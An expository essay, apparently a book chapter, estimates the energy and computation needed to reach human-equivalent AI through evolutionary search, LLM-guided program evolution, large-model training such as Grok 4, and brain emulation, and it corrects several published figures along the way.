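The designers of an image classifier, a network that identifies what is in a picture, have to choose which operations it performs and how the output of one feeds into the next. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal et al., 2018) used evolutionary search to make some of these choices. People fixed the overall structure, a stack of repeated modules, and the search chose operations for the modules from a short list and how to connect them.

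The program kept a population of 100 networks. In each cycle it picked 25 at random, copied the most accurate one, and usually changed one connection or operation in the copy. It then trained the copy by gradient descent and tested it on pictures held back from training. To make room, it deleted the oldest network rather than the least accurate. A design that had scored well by luck therefore survived only if its descendants also did well.

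In one search, researchers trained 20,000 small networks on 450 graphics chips in about seven days. If each chip used 250 watts, the search used 19 megawatt-hours (MWh), or just under one kilowatt-hour per candidate. The researchers then enlarged the best design by hand and trained it for longer. The enlarged network set a record on ImageNet, where its first guess was correct 83.9 per cent of the time, and was the first evolved classifier to beat hand-designed ones.

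They also compared evolution with random choice and with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from the scores to propose better designs. Evolution found good designs sooner than either. Reinforcement learning eventually matched evolution's accuracy, but with networks that took more computation to run. All three methods rearranged the same human-made parts, so the comparison doesn't show that evolution could have invented those parts.

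*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) applied a similar search to the transformer, testing candidates on English-to-German translation. A full training run took ten hours on one of Google's chips, too long to repeat for every candidate, so the researchers set hurdles. Each candidate trained for 60,000 steps, and only those that scored above the population's average got more training, up to 240,000 steps. More than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates failed the first hurdle. The search took 979 million training steps instead of the 3.6 billion it would have needed without hurdles.

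Early stopping can discard candidates that start slowly but would do well later, as it could with the simulated children discussed earlier. Because early stopping freed computation to test more candidates, So and colleagues accepted this risk. In smaller trials, searches with hurdles gave the best average result. The best single network came from a search that stopped every candidate early, but that method also produced some much worse networks.

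The winner, the Evolved Transformer, improved most on the original at small sizes. With about seven million weights, it scored 0.7 points higher than the original on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, but the gain was only 0.2 points with over 200 million weights.

The search started from a population of transformers. When So and colleagues started from random designs instead, the best networks were worse than the ordinary transformer. Their average perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, was 5.23, compared with 4.75 for the transformer and 4.50 for the best networks from searches that started from it.

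### A search that used far less energy than people thought

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that this search emitted 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes. This corresponds to 656 MWh of energy, or 2.4 × 10^12 joules. On the central estimate used earlier, that would be enough to simulate two human lives of thirty years each.

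The energy estimate starts from the search's 979 million steps. The large version of the transformer takes 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight Nvidia P100 chips, so at that speed the search would have taken 274,120 hours. Multiplying this by the computer's power draw of 1,515 watts, and by 1.58 for cooling and other overheads, gives the estimated energy use.

In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues found that the search had used only 7.5 MWh. The candidates were based on a smaller transformer than Strubell and colleagues had assumed, and each training step processed an eighth as much text. Google also ran the search on its TPU v2 chips, in a data centre with low energy overheads. The table applies the corrections one at a time.

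| Correction | Divide by | Energy left (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | – | 656 |
| Smaller network | 2.3 | 281 |
| Less text per step | 8 | 35 |
| More efficient chips | 3.3 | 10.7 |
| Lower data-centre overheads | 1.4 | 7.5 |

The smaller network and smaller steps together account for a factor of 18.7, which came from an error about what the search had done. The remaining factor of 4.7 is less of a mistake, because Strubell and colleagues had modelled common chips in an average data centre, which is reasonable for estimating the energy most people would have needed to run the search.

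Their own table showed that the estimated cost of the search depended heavily on the hardware. At cloud prices, the search would have cost between $0.9 million and $3.2 million on P100 chips, but between $44,000 and $147,000 on a TPU v2. The table listed the TPU search as taking 32,623 hours, almost exactly the time that Patterson and colleagues later used. Strubell and colleagues left the TPU's energy column blank because they had no public figure for its power use.

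Patterson and colleagues were not neutral, since most of them worked at Google and they included all three creators of the Evolved Transformer. But the settings they corrected were in the original paper, and the running time agrees with their critics' figure. Even if the chips had used their full rated 280 watts instead of the measured 208, the search would have needed only about 10 MWh.

The 7.5 MWh excludes fifteen smaller searches that So and colleagues ran beforehand to compare methods. The twelve whose size can be worked out from the paper took about 5.3 billion training steps. At the same energy per step as the main search, they would have used another 40 MWh. The whole project therefore used at least six times as much energy as the search that produced the winner, but only about a fourteenth of the original estimate.

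Journalists made the confusion worse by presenting the five-car figure as the emissions from training a single model. The figure was for a search, which a designer needs to run only once for a type of problem because other people can reuse the result. The correction also spread slowly, and *Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of the field's emissions, repeated the original figure two years after it was corrected.

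Reusing a design found by evolutionary search can save more energy than the search used. Patterson and colleagues calculate that using the Evolved Transformer for Meena, a Google chatbot, saved 48.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide in training, compared with 3.2 tonnes emitted by the search. That saving may be an overestimate. In their side-by-side measurements on the same chips, the evolved design used 25 per cent less energy than the original, which would have saved about 32 tonnes for Meena, still ten times the emissions from the search.

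Gradient descent may be able to design networks as well as evolutionary search does, with less computation. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) describes a search that adjusts the design by gradients instead of training each candidate separately. Each run cost about $1,250. The evolutionary search that produced the Evolved Transformer cost up to $150,000 and needed about 874 times as many training steps. The networks found by the gradient-based search did slightly better than the Evolved Transformer in three of four comparisons.

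The dispute also matters for estimates of how much computation and energy it would take to evolve a mind. Multiplying 15,000 candidates by a long training run at full size, using the assumptions of Strubell and colleagues, gives about 2,400 MWh, some 320 times the true figure. Estimates that assume every candidate lives a full human life could be too high for the same reason. But the performance of small translation networks turned out to be a good predictor of how larger ones would perform, and nobody knows whether this would be equally true of small or half-grown artificial brains and adult ones.

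### Evolving the weights

Evolution strategies use random trials to set a network's weights. The method makes many copies of the network, adds different random changes to each, and scores them. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives the next step as

θ_new = θ + α × (1/N) × Σ r_n ε_n

Here θ stands for all the weights, *N* is the number of copies, ε_n is the random change to copy *n*, r_n is that copy's score relative to the others, and α is the step size.

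If one copy has a certain weight raised and does better than average, and another has it lowered and does worse, both results are reasons to raise the weight. The next network combines the results from all the copies rather than keeping any one of them, so the method is closer to estimating a gradient than to natural selection.

In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks this way to play Atari games and control simulated walking robots. The work was easy to divide among computers because each machine had to send only its scores. The others could recreate its random changes from a shared set of random numbers.

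Those networks were tiny compared with today's language models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed that the method also works on models with billions of weights, which most researchers had doubted. They adjusted all the weights without calculating any gradients. According to *Beyond the Best Guess*, the results were competitive with reinforcement learning on several kinds of task, including mathematical reasoning.

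This is surprising if the number of trials has to grow in proportion to the number of weights, as in the simple case worked through earlier. The likely explanation is that Qiu and colleagues were fine-tuning, that is, adjusting a model that had already learned from a huge amount of text. If only a few combinations of weight changes affect the result, the search is much easier than one would expect from the number of weights.

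Reinforcement learning, the rival method, also provides less information than gradient descent usually has. During the main training of a language model, every word of the text provides a measure of how wrong the model's prediction was. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model may write a thousand words before its answer is marked right or wrong. The gradient is then estimated from that one result, so gradient descent loses much of its advantage over evolutionary search.

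Evolution strategies also need less computation for each answer, because they only have to generate it. Reinforcement learning has to generate the answer and then run it through the network forwards and backwards, which takes about four times as much computation in total. Whether evolution uses less computation overall depends on how many more answers it needs.

Memory was another obstacle. Networks store their weights in large tables called matrices, and a full random change to a matrix is as big as the matrix itself. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced a method called EGGROLL that builds the change from two narrow matrices:

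E = (1/√r) × A Bᵀ

If the original matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a full change needs almost 17 million random numbers. With *r* = 1, *A* and *B* together need only 8,192. Every candidate can share the calculation that uses the original matrix and add its own small correction. Each correction can alter the network only in a very restricted way, but the restriction largely disappears when the program adds up thousands of these changes.

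Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, analysed how the shortcut affects accuracy. In a simplified model, the smallest possible matrices add only 0.098 per cent to the estimate's random error when the original matrix is 4,096 wide. When the score is a quadratic function of the weights, the average update points exactly along the gradient.

EGGROLL tests each random change together with its opposite. Kaya and Hashemi found a way to skip the second test. They compared the two versions at equal running time in fourteen settings, with models of up to 14 billion weights. Their version did significantly better in eleven settings and significantly worse in none.

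We can roughly estimate the energy from the size of the model. Running a model with 14 billion weights takes about 28 billion FLOP for each word or piece of a word. An answer of 1,000 pieces would take 2.8 × 10^13 FLOP, or 28 joules at 10^12 FLOP per joule. That is less than the 90 joules Winfield's workstation needed to test a simple robot. If a run made 100 updates with 1,000 candidates each, and every candidate answered 100 questions, it would use about 78 kilowatt-hours. The real figure could easily be ten times higher, because chips run below their rated efficiency when generating text.

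The method may be most useful where ordinary gradients don't exist. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies EGGROLL to networks whose artificial neurons either fire or stay silent, as real ones do. A tiny change to a weight usually has no effect on whether such a neuron fires, but occasionally it is enough to make the neuron fire.

### Programs rewritten by a language model

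A random change to a computer program usually breaks it. Since about 2022, researchers have increasingly asked language models to propose the changes instead. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes models in this role as "intelligent mutation operators".

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

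1. It picks earlier programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model suggests changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. If the program is correct and ranks highly, it goes into the database.

AlphaEvolve can keep its programs diverse by maintaining separate populations or by saving the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

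Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It also reported that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve has also been used in circuit design and pure mathematics. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes new mathematical constructions found with it.

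According to the AlphaEvolve paper, thousands of proposals can be enough, whereas FunSearch, an earlier system, used millions. If a model with 100 billion active weights processed 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for each proposal, 5,000 proposals would take about 10^19 FLOP, or 3 kilowatt-hours at the chips' rated efficiency. Running the evaluator would use additional computation and energy, and for some problems far more than the language model.

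Users spend much of their effort specifying what the system should look for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. Taylor and Massey had the same problem with their swimming creatures, which kept evolving ways to score well without swimming.

Other groups have built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's results on five of nine problems. It also beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine when all three had the same budget. CodeEvolve's developers ran these comparisons themselves, using AlphaEvolve's published scores because its code is not public.

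### An agent that rewrites its own code

AlphaEvolve improves programs for its users. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also improves the program doing the improving. It evolves coding agents, which consist of a language model and the software that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial, but it tests changes instead of requiring a proof.

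The search began with one agent that had two simple tools. In each round, the system chose a parent from an archive, favouring agents that scored well and had few offspring. The parent examined records of its attempts at programming problems, suggested a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. If the copy ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive. Low-scoring agents stayed in the archive and always had some chance of becoming parents.

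After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The new features included better editing tools and a way for the agent to review its own solutions. The system did worse when the original agent made all the changes, or when each new agent could build only on the latest one. This suggests that both self-modification and the archive helped.

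The gains are in one respect smaller than they sound, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately began with a simple agent to make improvement easy to see, and human developers had already built agents with much better tools. The language model itself never changed. Zhang and colleagues say such a system could in principle rewrite its own training program and train a new model, but they left this for later because it would take so much computation.

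To save money, they first tried each new agent on only ten tasks and gave more to the promising ones. If the agents averaged 60 tasks each and used a million tokens per task, a model with 100 billion active weights would need about 10^21 FLOP for the whole run. That is roughly 270 kilowatt-hours at rated efficiency, about 1/28 of the energy used by the Evolved Transformer search. These inputs are guesses, but even ten times as much energy would be modest.

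Later systems change how the search chooses parents or what it can rewrite. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, scores an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. This could preserve an agent that performs poorly but has better descendants, like the program in Avida that lost half its fitness just before its offspring evolved EQU. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* mentions Hyperagents (2026), which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents also share experience with each other.

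### Clune's case for AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist and a senior author of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, has argued that searches like these could lead to general intelligence. Clune (2019) contrasts two approaches in *AI-GAs*. On the manual path, researchers invent each component that intelligence needs and then work out how to combine them. The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn to produce general AI with as little human design as possible.

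Such an algorithm would need to do three things automatically: find network structures, find learning methods, and create environments worth learning in. The image classifiers and the Evolved Transformer are examples of finding network structures. Clune thought creating environments was the hardest and least understood of the three tasks. POET, the program that evolved obstacle courses together with its walking robots, was an early attempt at it.

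Clune's main evidence comes from the history of machine learning. Researchers spent decades writing rules for recognising edges and textures in pictures. They then let programs learn how to combine hand-written rules, and from about 2012 they found that networks that learned everything from the pictures did better. He expected learning to replace human design of the networks and learning methods themselves in the same way.

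He also argued that this is the only approach we know can work, because natural selection has already produced intelligence. He admitted that evolution had used "unfathomable amounts of computation", and left open how to reproduce its success with much less. He thought his approach was more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, partly because it could easily use ever more powerful computers, but he was very uncertain.

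The history is clearer evidence for learning than for evolution, because gradient descent, not evolutionary search, replaced the hand-written rules for vision. Clune would use gradients where they work, but the outer search would still face the limit Byrnes described, because every test requires running a learning system.

The Evolved Transformer search could try 15,000 designs because each candidate trained for only about two hours on average. A single GPT-3 training run took 1,287 megawatt-hours, so 15,000 runs of that size would take about 19 terawatt-hours, or about 5 per cent of what the world's data centres used in 2024. An AI company might be able to afford some search at that scale if it tested designs on smaller models and stopped weak candidates early. A search over learning methods would be harder to shorten, because the best method might show its advantage only after a long time.

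Clune's description of the manual path has also held up poorly. He feared that researchers would have to combine dozens or hundreds of separate components in a project like the Apollo programme. Instead, large language models gained a wide range of abilities from one fairly simple design trained on a lot of text. That fits his prediction that learning would replace hand-built parts, but it weakens his case for automated search through designs, because people found a good enough design themselves.

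### Does this count as evolving intelligence from scratch?

A search is still artificial evolution when a language model proposes the changes, because artificial evolution doesn't require random mutation. Plant breeders don't rely on it either when they choose which varieties to cross.

Evolutionary search in current AI development starts with language models that have already learned from programs people wrote. Lenski and colleagues' digital organisms never found EQU without rewards for simpler functions, but a modern language model can write it at once. That prior knowledge is why the Darwin Gödel Machine could make progress with 80 new agents instead of billions.

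Natural selection didn't start afresh with every species either, but it built on genes it had produced itself. Mammals inherited genes for building bodies, which had already been useful for hundreds of millions of years, so a mutation in one of those genes could change the length of a limb without ruining the animal. The language model's knowledge, however, came from gradient descent on human writing, so the search begins with the product of the intelligence it would need to evolve.

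Most of the computation also took place before the search began. Training GPT-4 took roughly 20,000 times the 10^21 FLOP estimated for a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Millions of people use the same model, so it would be unfair to attribute all of its training to one search, but leaving it out altogether would greatly understate the computation evolution requires.

It is sensible for engineers to use a trained model if it proposes better changes than chance, and they could reach human-equivalent AI this way regardless of how much evolution contributed. Evolution's contribution does matter for Winfield's estimate, because a language model reduces the number of generations and candidates by supplying knowledge that a blind search would have to discover. Researchers could measure the model's contribution by running the same search with the same tests but replacing the model's suggestions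 with random edits.

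## The energy costs of design and of reverse engineering

Winfield listed three routes to human-equivalent AI: design, reverse engineering and artificial evolution. People have built enough using the first two to compare real energy use with the estimates for evolution. AI companies have designed and trained large language models, and neuroscientists have mapped small brains and run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain.

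### The electricity that trained Grok 4

The largest training run with a published estimate produced Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The leading models of 2026 have probably used more, because training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Epoch AI estimated the electricity from the time the chips spent working:

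- Training took about 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, each rated at up to 700 watts.
- Switches and other equipment bring the power to 2.03 times what the chips draw.
- Cooling and power conversion add another 20 per cent.
- On average, a training run draws about three-quarters of its peak power.

Multiplying these gives roughly 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 1.1 × 10^15 joules. That works out to about 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, a little under half of the 10^12 used in earlier conversions. If an evolutionary search ran at this efficiency, its energy estimates would roughly double.

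The two figures also imply that the chips delivered about 56 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed, which is high for a training run. At 40 per cent, the same computation would have taken about 440 GWh. Epoch AI warns that its inputs come largely from xAI's vague public statements, so an error of that size wouldn't be surprising.

On Carlsmith's central estimate, Grok 4's training took as much computation as 500 human brains perform in thirty years. It took as much energy as 56,000 brains use in that time, because a brain does far more computation per joule. The world uses that much energy in about a minute. Winfield's 100,000 EJ would power about 90 million such training runs. The evolution anchor is 200 trillion times the computation of one run.

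If the computation used in training runs kept growing fivefold a year, a run would match the evolution anchor in about twenty years, but the trend can't last that long. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year. Twenty more doublings from the energy used to train Grok 4 would give about 1,200 EJ, two years of the world's present use. Even that would be enough only if chips beat the room-temperature Landauer limit by a factor of about 30. Ostrovsky thinks training could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. A hundred days at that power would take 0.09 EJ, which the world uses in an hour and a quarter.

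### Failed runs and borrowed text

Winfield's total for evolution allowed for failed runs, so a total for design should too. Ostrovsky reports that the final training run accounts for less than a quarter of what the developers OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spend on computation for research and development. The rest goes on experiments, abandoned work and unreleased models. If the final run made up a similar share of xAI's computation, developing Grok 4 took more than 1,200 GWh, about as much energy as the world uses in four minutes.

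The training text is a bigger omission. Suppose Grok 4 learned from ten trillion words, and people wrote them at 1,000 words an hour while their bodies used 100 watts. The writing alone would have taken 1,000 GWh, three times as much energy as the training run. The writers also had to grow up and learn what they wrote about, with brains that natural selection had produced. The corrected lower bound for the energy their ancestors used is 790 EJ, which is 700,000 times the energy used to train Grok 4.

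Engineers don't have to spend this energy again, because the text already exists, so it is reasonable to leave it out when estimating how much energy the next AI will take. But we can't conclude from Grok 4 that design can produce intelligence with a tiny fraction of the energy evolution used, because Grok 4 was trained on a vast record of what evolved minds had thought.

### How near the models are to human equivalence

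By 2026, language models could converse on almost any subject and powered popular agents that write software. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes them as replicating more and more aspects of human behaviour. They are far more general than the chess and Go programs Winfield had in mind when he wrote that each existing AI system was very good at just one thing.

Winfield's standard for human equivalence is still demanding. He wanted a machine that learns over years of development, applies what it has learned to completely different problems, and can infer what people believe and intend. He also thought that intelligence needs a body and that engineers did not yet know how to design the two together. He was confident that robots would not be smarter than humans by 2049.

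*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) argued that even building a footpath required more computational performance than any AI system of the time could achieve. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that no computer will ever match human intelligence.

The 310 GWh is therefore the energy used to build a system with many human abilities, and nobody knows how much the remaining ones will take. If they took a thousand times as much energy, the total would be about 1.1 EJ, roughly the same as the estimate for simulating a million thirty-year lives. If they depend on a learning method that nobody has invented, we can't estimate the energy by scaling up Grok 4.

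### From brain tissue to a working model

Reverse engineering avoids the need to search for a design by copying one that works. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe how researchers would go about it:

1. **Recording.** While the animal is alive, researchers record when its neurons fire. They use electrodes, or proteins that light up when a cell is active.
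2. **Scanning.** After the animal's death, they preserve the brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
3. **Mapping.** Software lines up the images and traces each neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.
4. **Simulation.** Programmers give each neuron an equation and connect the neurons according to the map. They adjust the settings until the model's activity matches the recordings, then link the model to a virtual body or a robot.

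Zanichelli and colleagues call the result a simulation if it behaves like the original, and an emulation only if it does so for the same internal reasons. Schons told the Allen Institute that, by this definition of simulation, large language models are in a sense brain simulators.

Scanning a brain can use a lot of energy, even before anyone runs a model. Schons cites a 2023 plan for mapping a mouse brain that needed 20 electron microscopes to run continuously for about five years. If each used 10 kilowatts, including cooling, the scan would take about 9 GWh. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a human brain would produce 2,000 to 2,800 times as much data as a mouse brain, so scanning one the same way would take around 20,000 GWh, or 0.07 EJ.

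The images would then take up at least 2 zettabytes (2 × 10^21 bytes). Storing them would require 100 million 20-terabyte hard drives, which would draw about 700 megawatts at 7 watts each. The best compression methods reduce the data by a factor of up to 128, which would cut the power to about 5.5 megawatts.

Newer methods may need far less microscope time. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak brain tissue in a polymer that swells it to up to twenty times its normal size, so ordinary light microscopes can show the connections. Schons thinks this method and better tracing software could produce a complete mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million.

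### Worms, flies and mice

Biologists spent fifteen years mapping the connections between the roughly 300 neurons of *C. elegans*, publishing the result in 1986. They have since mapped about ten more worms. Even so, the best model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, BAAIWorm, includes only 136 of the neurons. It steers a virtual body towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag, but doesn't reproduce the rest of the worm's behaviour.

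The obstacle to simulating a worm's nervous system is missing data rather than computing power. Schons notes that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons. But even in worms held still, researchers have recorded only about half the neurons at once, and only for minutes. The share falls below a third when a worm can crawl, because it bends and swings its head so much. A wiring map doesn't make up for the missing recordings. When one group stimulated neurons and measured how the others responded, across 23,433 pairs, the signals often took routes that researchers wouldn't predict from the wiring alone.

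Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks predicted a worm's brain activity accurately for at most about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that predicting nine times as far ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, and researchers have mapped all the connections between them. In 2024, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used the map to build a model of the whole brain. When they gave the model's taste neurons a simulated sugar signal, the resulting activity was reasonably close to recordings from real flies. The model could reproduce an act of feeding or grooming, but the group had silenced most of the simulated brain to keep the rest of its activity from interfering. The model couldn't fly or learn. Schons says a gaming computer can run a brain of this size.

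The mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. The largest piece mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the traced cells.

Simulations cover much more of the brain than maps do. Researchers used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses of mouse cortex. The Allen Institute, which took part, explains that the program divides each branching neuron into many compartments and tracks the voltage and flow of ions in each. Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* describes the simulation as a way to run virtual experiments on diseases and seizures. But the researchers had to infer most of the wiring because only a cubic millimetre had been mapped.

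*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary by the State of Brain Emulation Report team, concludes that the main barrier to better models is experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. Schons expects a convincing model of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years. His optimistic dates are the 2030s for a mouse model and the late 2040s for a human model, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but he says the human model could take 20 to 50 years longer.

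### Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation covered five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120 of real speed. They based the wiring on an MRI scan of one of the researchers, but the scan is far too coarse to show individual cells. According to Schons, each simulated neuron had about 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

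The table compares this with two other simulations, from *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) and *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025). The energy figures are new estimates that assume the K computer drew 12 megawatts and each graphics chip in the other two simulations used 500 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment.

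| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Time to simulate one second | Energy for that second | Energy per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network on the K computer | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 41 minutes | 3 × 10^10 J | 2,700 microjoules |
| 32 areas of macaque cortex, on 32 chips | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 15 seconds | 240,000 J | 10 microjoules |
| Fudan's human-scale model | 86 billion | 48 trillion | 2 minutes | 8 × 10^8 J | 18 microjoules |

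A human brain uses 20 joules a second, or at most 0.2 picojoules a second per synapse. Fudan's simulation therefore used about 40 million times as much energy as a brain, even though it had fewer synapses and very simple neurons.

At that rate, simulating a thirty-year life would take 3,600 years and 0.8 EJ. The energy is about 800,000 times the estimate based on Carlsmith's central figure, and eight times the 0.1 EJ that Winfield allowed for testing one human-equivalent individual. Winfield's figure itself looked far too high when we scaled up his robot run correctly. An evolutionary search that simulated a million lives this way would use as much energy as the world uses in about 1,400 years.

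Most of that energy isn't used for arithmetic, because each virtual neuron has to send signals to others on distant chips, and those chips often wait for messages instead of calculating. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. To address this problem, their program combines signals going the same way and sends some of them early, which it can do because signals in a real brain also take time to arrive. The simulation ran at 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1 per cent of the theoretical maximum for the processors it used.

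Feng and colleagues also saved memory by regenerating synapses when the program needed them instead of storing them all. This suits a model whose individual connections are random within a general plan. It wouldn't work for a scanned brain, because no short formula would reproduce the connections a person has built up over a lifetime.

Golosio and colleagues expect that JUPITER, a new supercomputer in Germany, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as the human cortex. This figure is a projection, and the largest simulations in the paper used 1,024 chips on a different machine. Futurism's *Computer Brain* incorrectly reported that the team had already demonstrated a simulation of the projected size.

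Small networks avoid much of the communication. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) describes a single computer that simulated the circuit beneath a square millimetre of cortex faster than real time. In the table, 32 such patches ran at one-fifteenth of real-time speed.

Specialised chips could also reduce the energy. Researchers compare machines by the energy per synaptic event (one signal crossing one synapse). *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) calculates this by dividing the total energy by the product of the number of signals sent and the average number of neurons each one reaches. According to *The effect of heterogeneity on decorrelation mechanisms in spiking neural networks* (2014), supercomputers of the time used tens of microjoules per event. Spikey, a chip whose circuits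 behave like neurons, used at most a thousandth of a microjoule.

Golosio and colleagues estimate that a square millimetre of cortex can produce a billion synaptic events per second. The human cortex covers roughly 200,000 square millimetres, so it could produce 2 × 10^14 events per second. Simulating them in real time would take 4 gigawatts at 20 microjoules per event, or 200 kilowatts at Spikey's energy per event. But Spikey's neurons had only 15 synapses each in that experiment, and a chip with thousands per neuron would have to send signals much further.

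### Winfield's conjecture about simulation

Winfield based his minimum energy for a fitness test on the conjecture that a simulation always uses more energy than the system it simulates. He made it while arguing that we don't live in a computer simulation. If the conjecture is right, simulating the whole universe would take more energy than the universe contains.

Every large brain simulation so far fits the conjecture by a wide margin, but as a general law it fails for simulations that leave things out. A hurricane releases heat at a rate of hundreds of terawatts, yet forecasters can simulate one on a computer that draws a few megawatts. Winfield could fairly reply that a forecast is a poor copy of a hurricane because it produces no rain, but forecasters don't need real rain to predict a storm. Similarly, an AI may not need most of what happens inside a neuron.

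His figure for AlphaGo, 50,000 times the energy that Lee Sedol used, is probably too high. It implies that AlphaGo drew about 5 megawatts. The largest version that its developers described in 2016 used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. At 300 watts each, they would have drawn 0.7 megawatts, about 7,000 times as much as Lee.

### Stiefel and Coggan's equation

Stiefel and Coggan argue that energy makes artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, highly unlikely on today's kind of chip. They estimate the power it would need as

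E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

They use these values:

- **E_brain** is the power of one human brain, which they put at 12 watts.
- **f** is how many times as much energy a computer needs to do the same computation as a brain, 2.7 × 10^13.
- **G** is the number of people whose combined intelligence the AI has to match, 8 billion.
- **s** is the margin by which it has to beat them, 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours.

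The product is 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2 per cent of the Sun's output. If the AI had to outdo only one person, it would still need 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 50 times the world's power consumption.

The estimate depends almost entirely on *f*, which is derived from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so the estimate scales the power up to 2.7 gigawatts. It then multiplies that by 30,000, because the simulation ran about 30,000 times slower than real time.

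The method is sound for that simulation, but the paper contains an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, not 9 × 10^8 as printed. Correcting this reduces *f* to 6.8 × 10^12, a quarter of the published value. An AI that outdid one person would then need 2.4 × 10^14 watts, which is still 13 times the world's energy use.

Human-equivalent AI doesn't have to outdo anyone, so *G* and *s* can both be 1. The remaining question is how closely the machine has to imitate a brain:

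| Basis for the estimate | Power to match one brain in real time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain simulation, corrected | 8 × 10^13 W | Four times the world's energy use |
| Fudan's simulation | 8 × 10^8 W | One large power station |
| Schons's 20,000 chips for the simplest neurons, at 1 kilowatt each | 2 × 10^7 W | 20,000 electric heaters |
| Carlsmith's central estimate, on current chips | 1,000 W | One electric heater |

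The third row assumes that the chips could keep up with real time. Schons doubts this because the chips would spend most of their time moving data. Even without that row, the estimates differ by a factor of 80 billion.

Stiefel and Coggan would choose the first row. They say that highly simplified neurons "will certainly not suffice", and that even the Blue Brain model leaves out so much biology that their figure is too low. They accept that copying the brain's function without its exact biology might lower the figure by a factor of a thousand, but say that this would not solve the problem. For an AI that has to outdo one person, it would nearly solve it, because the project would be extremely expensive but no longer impossible. Their published figure would fall to 9.7 × 10^11 watts, slightly less than the generating capacity of the United States, and the corrected figure would fall to about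 a fifth of that capacity.

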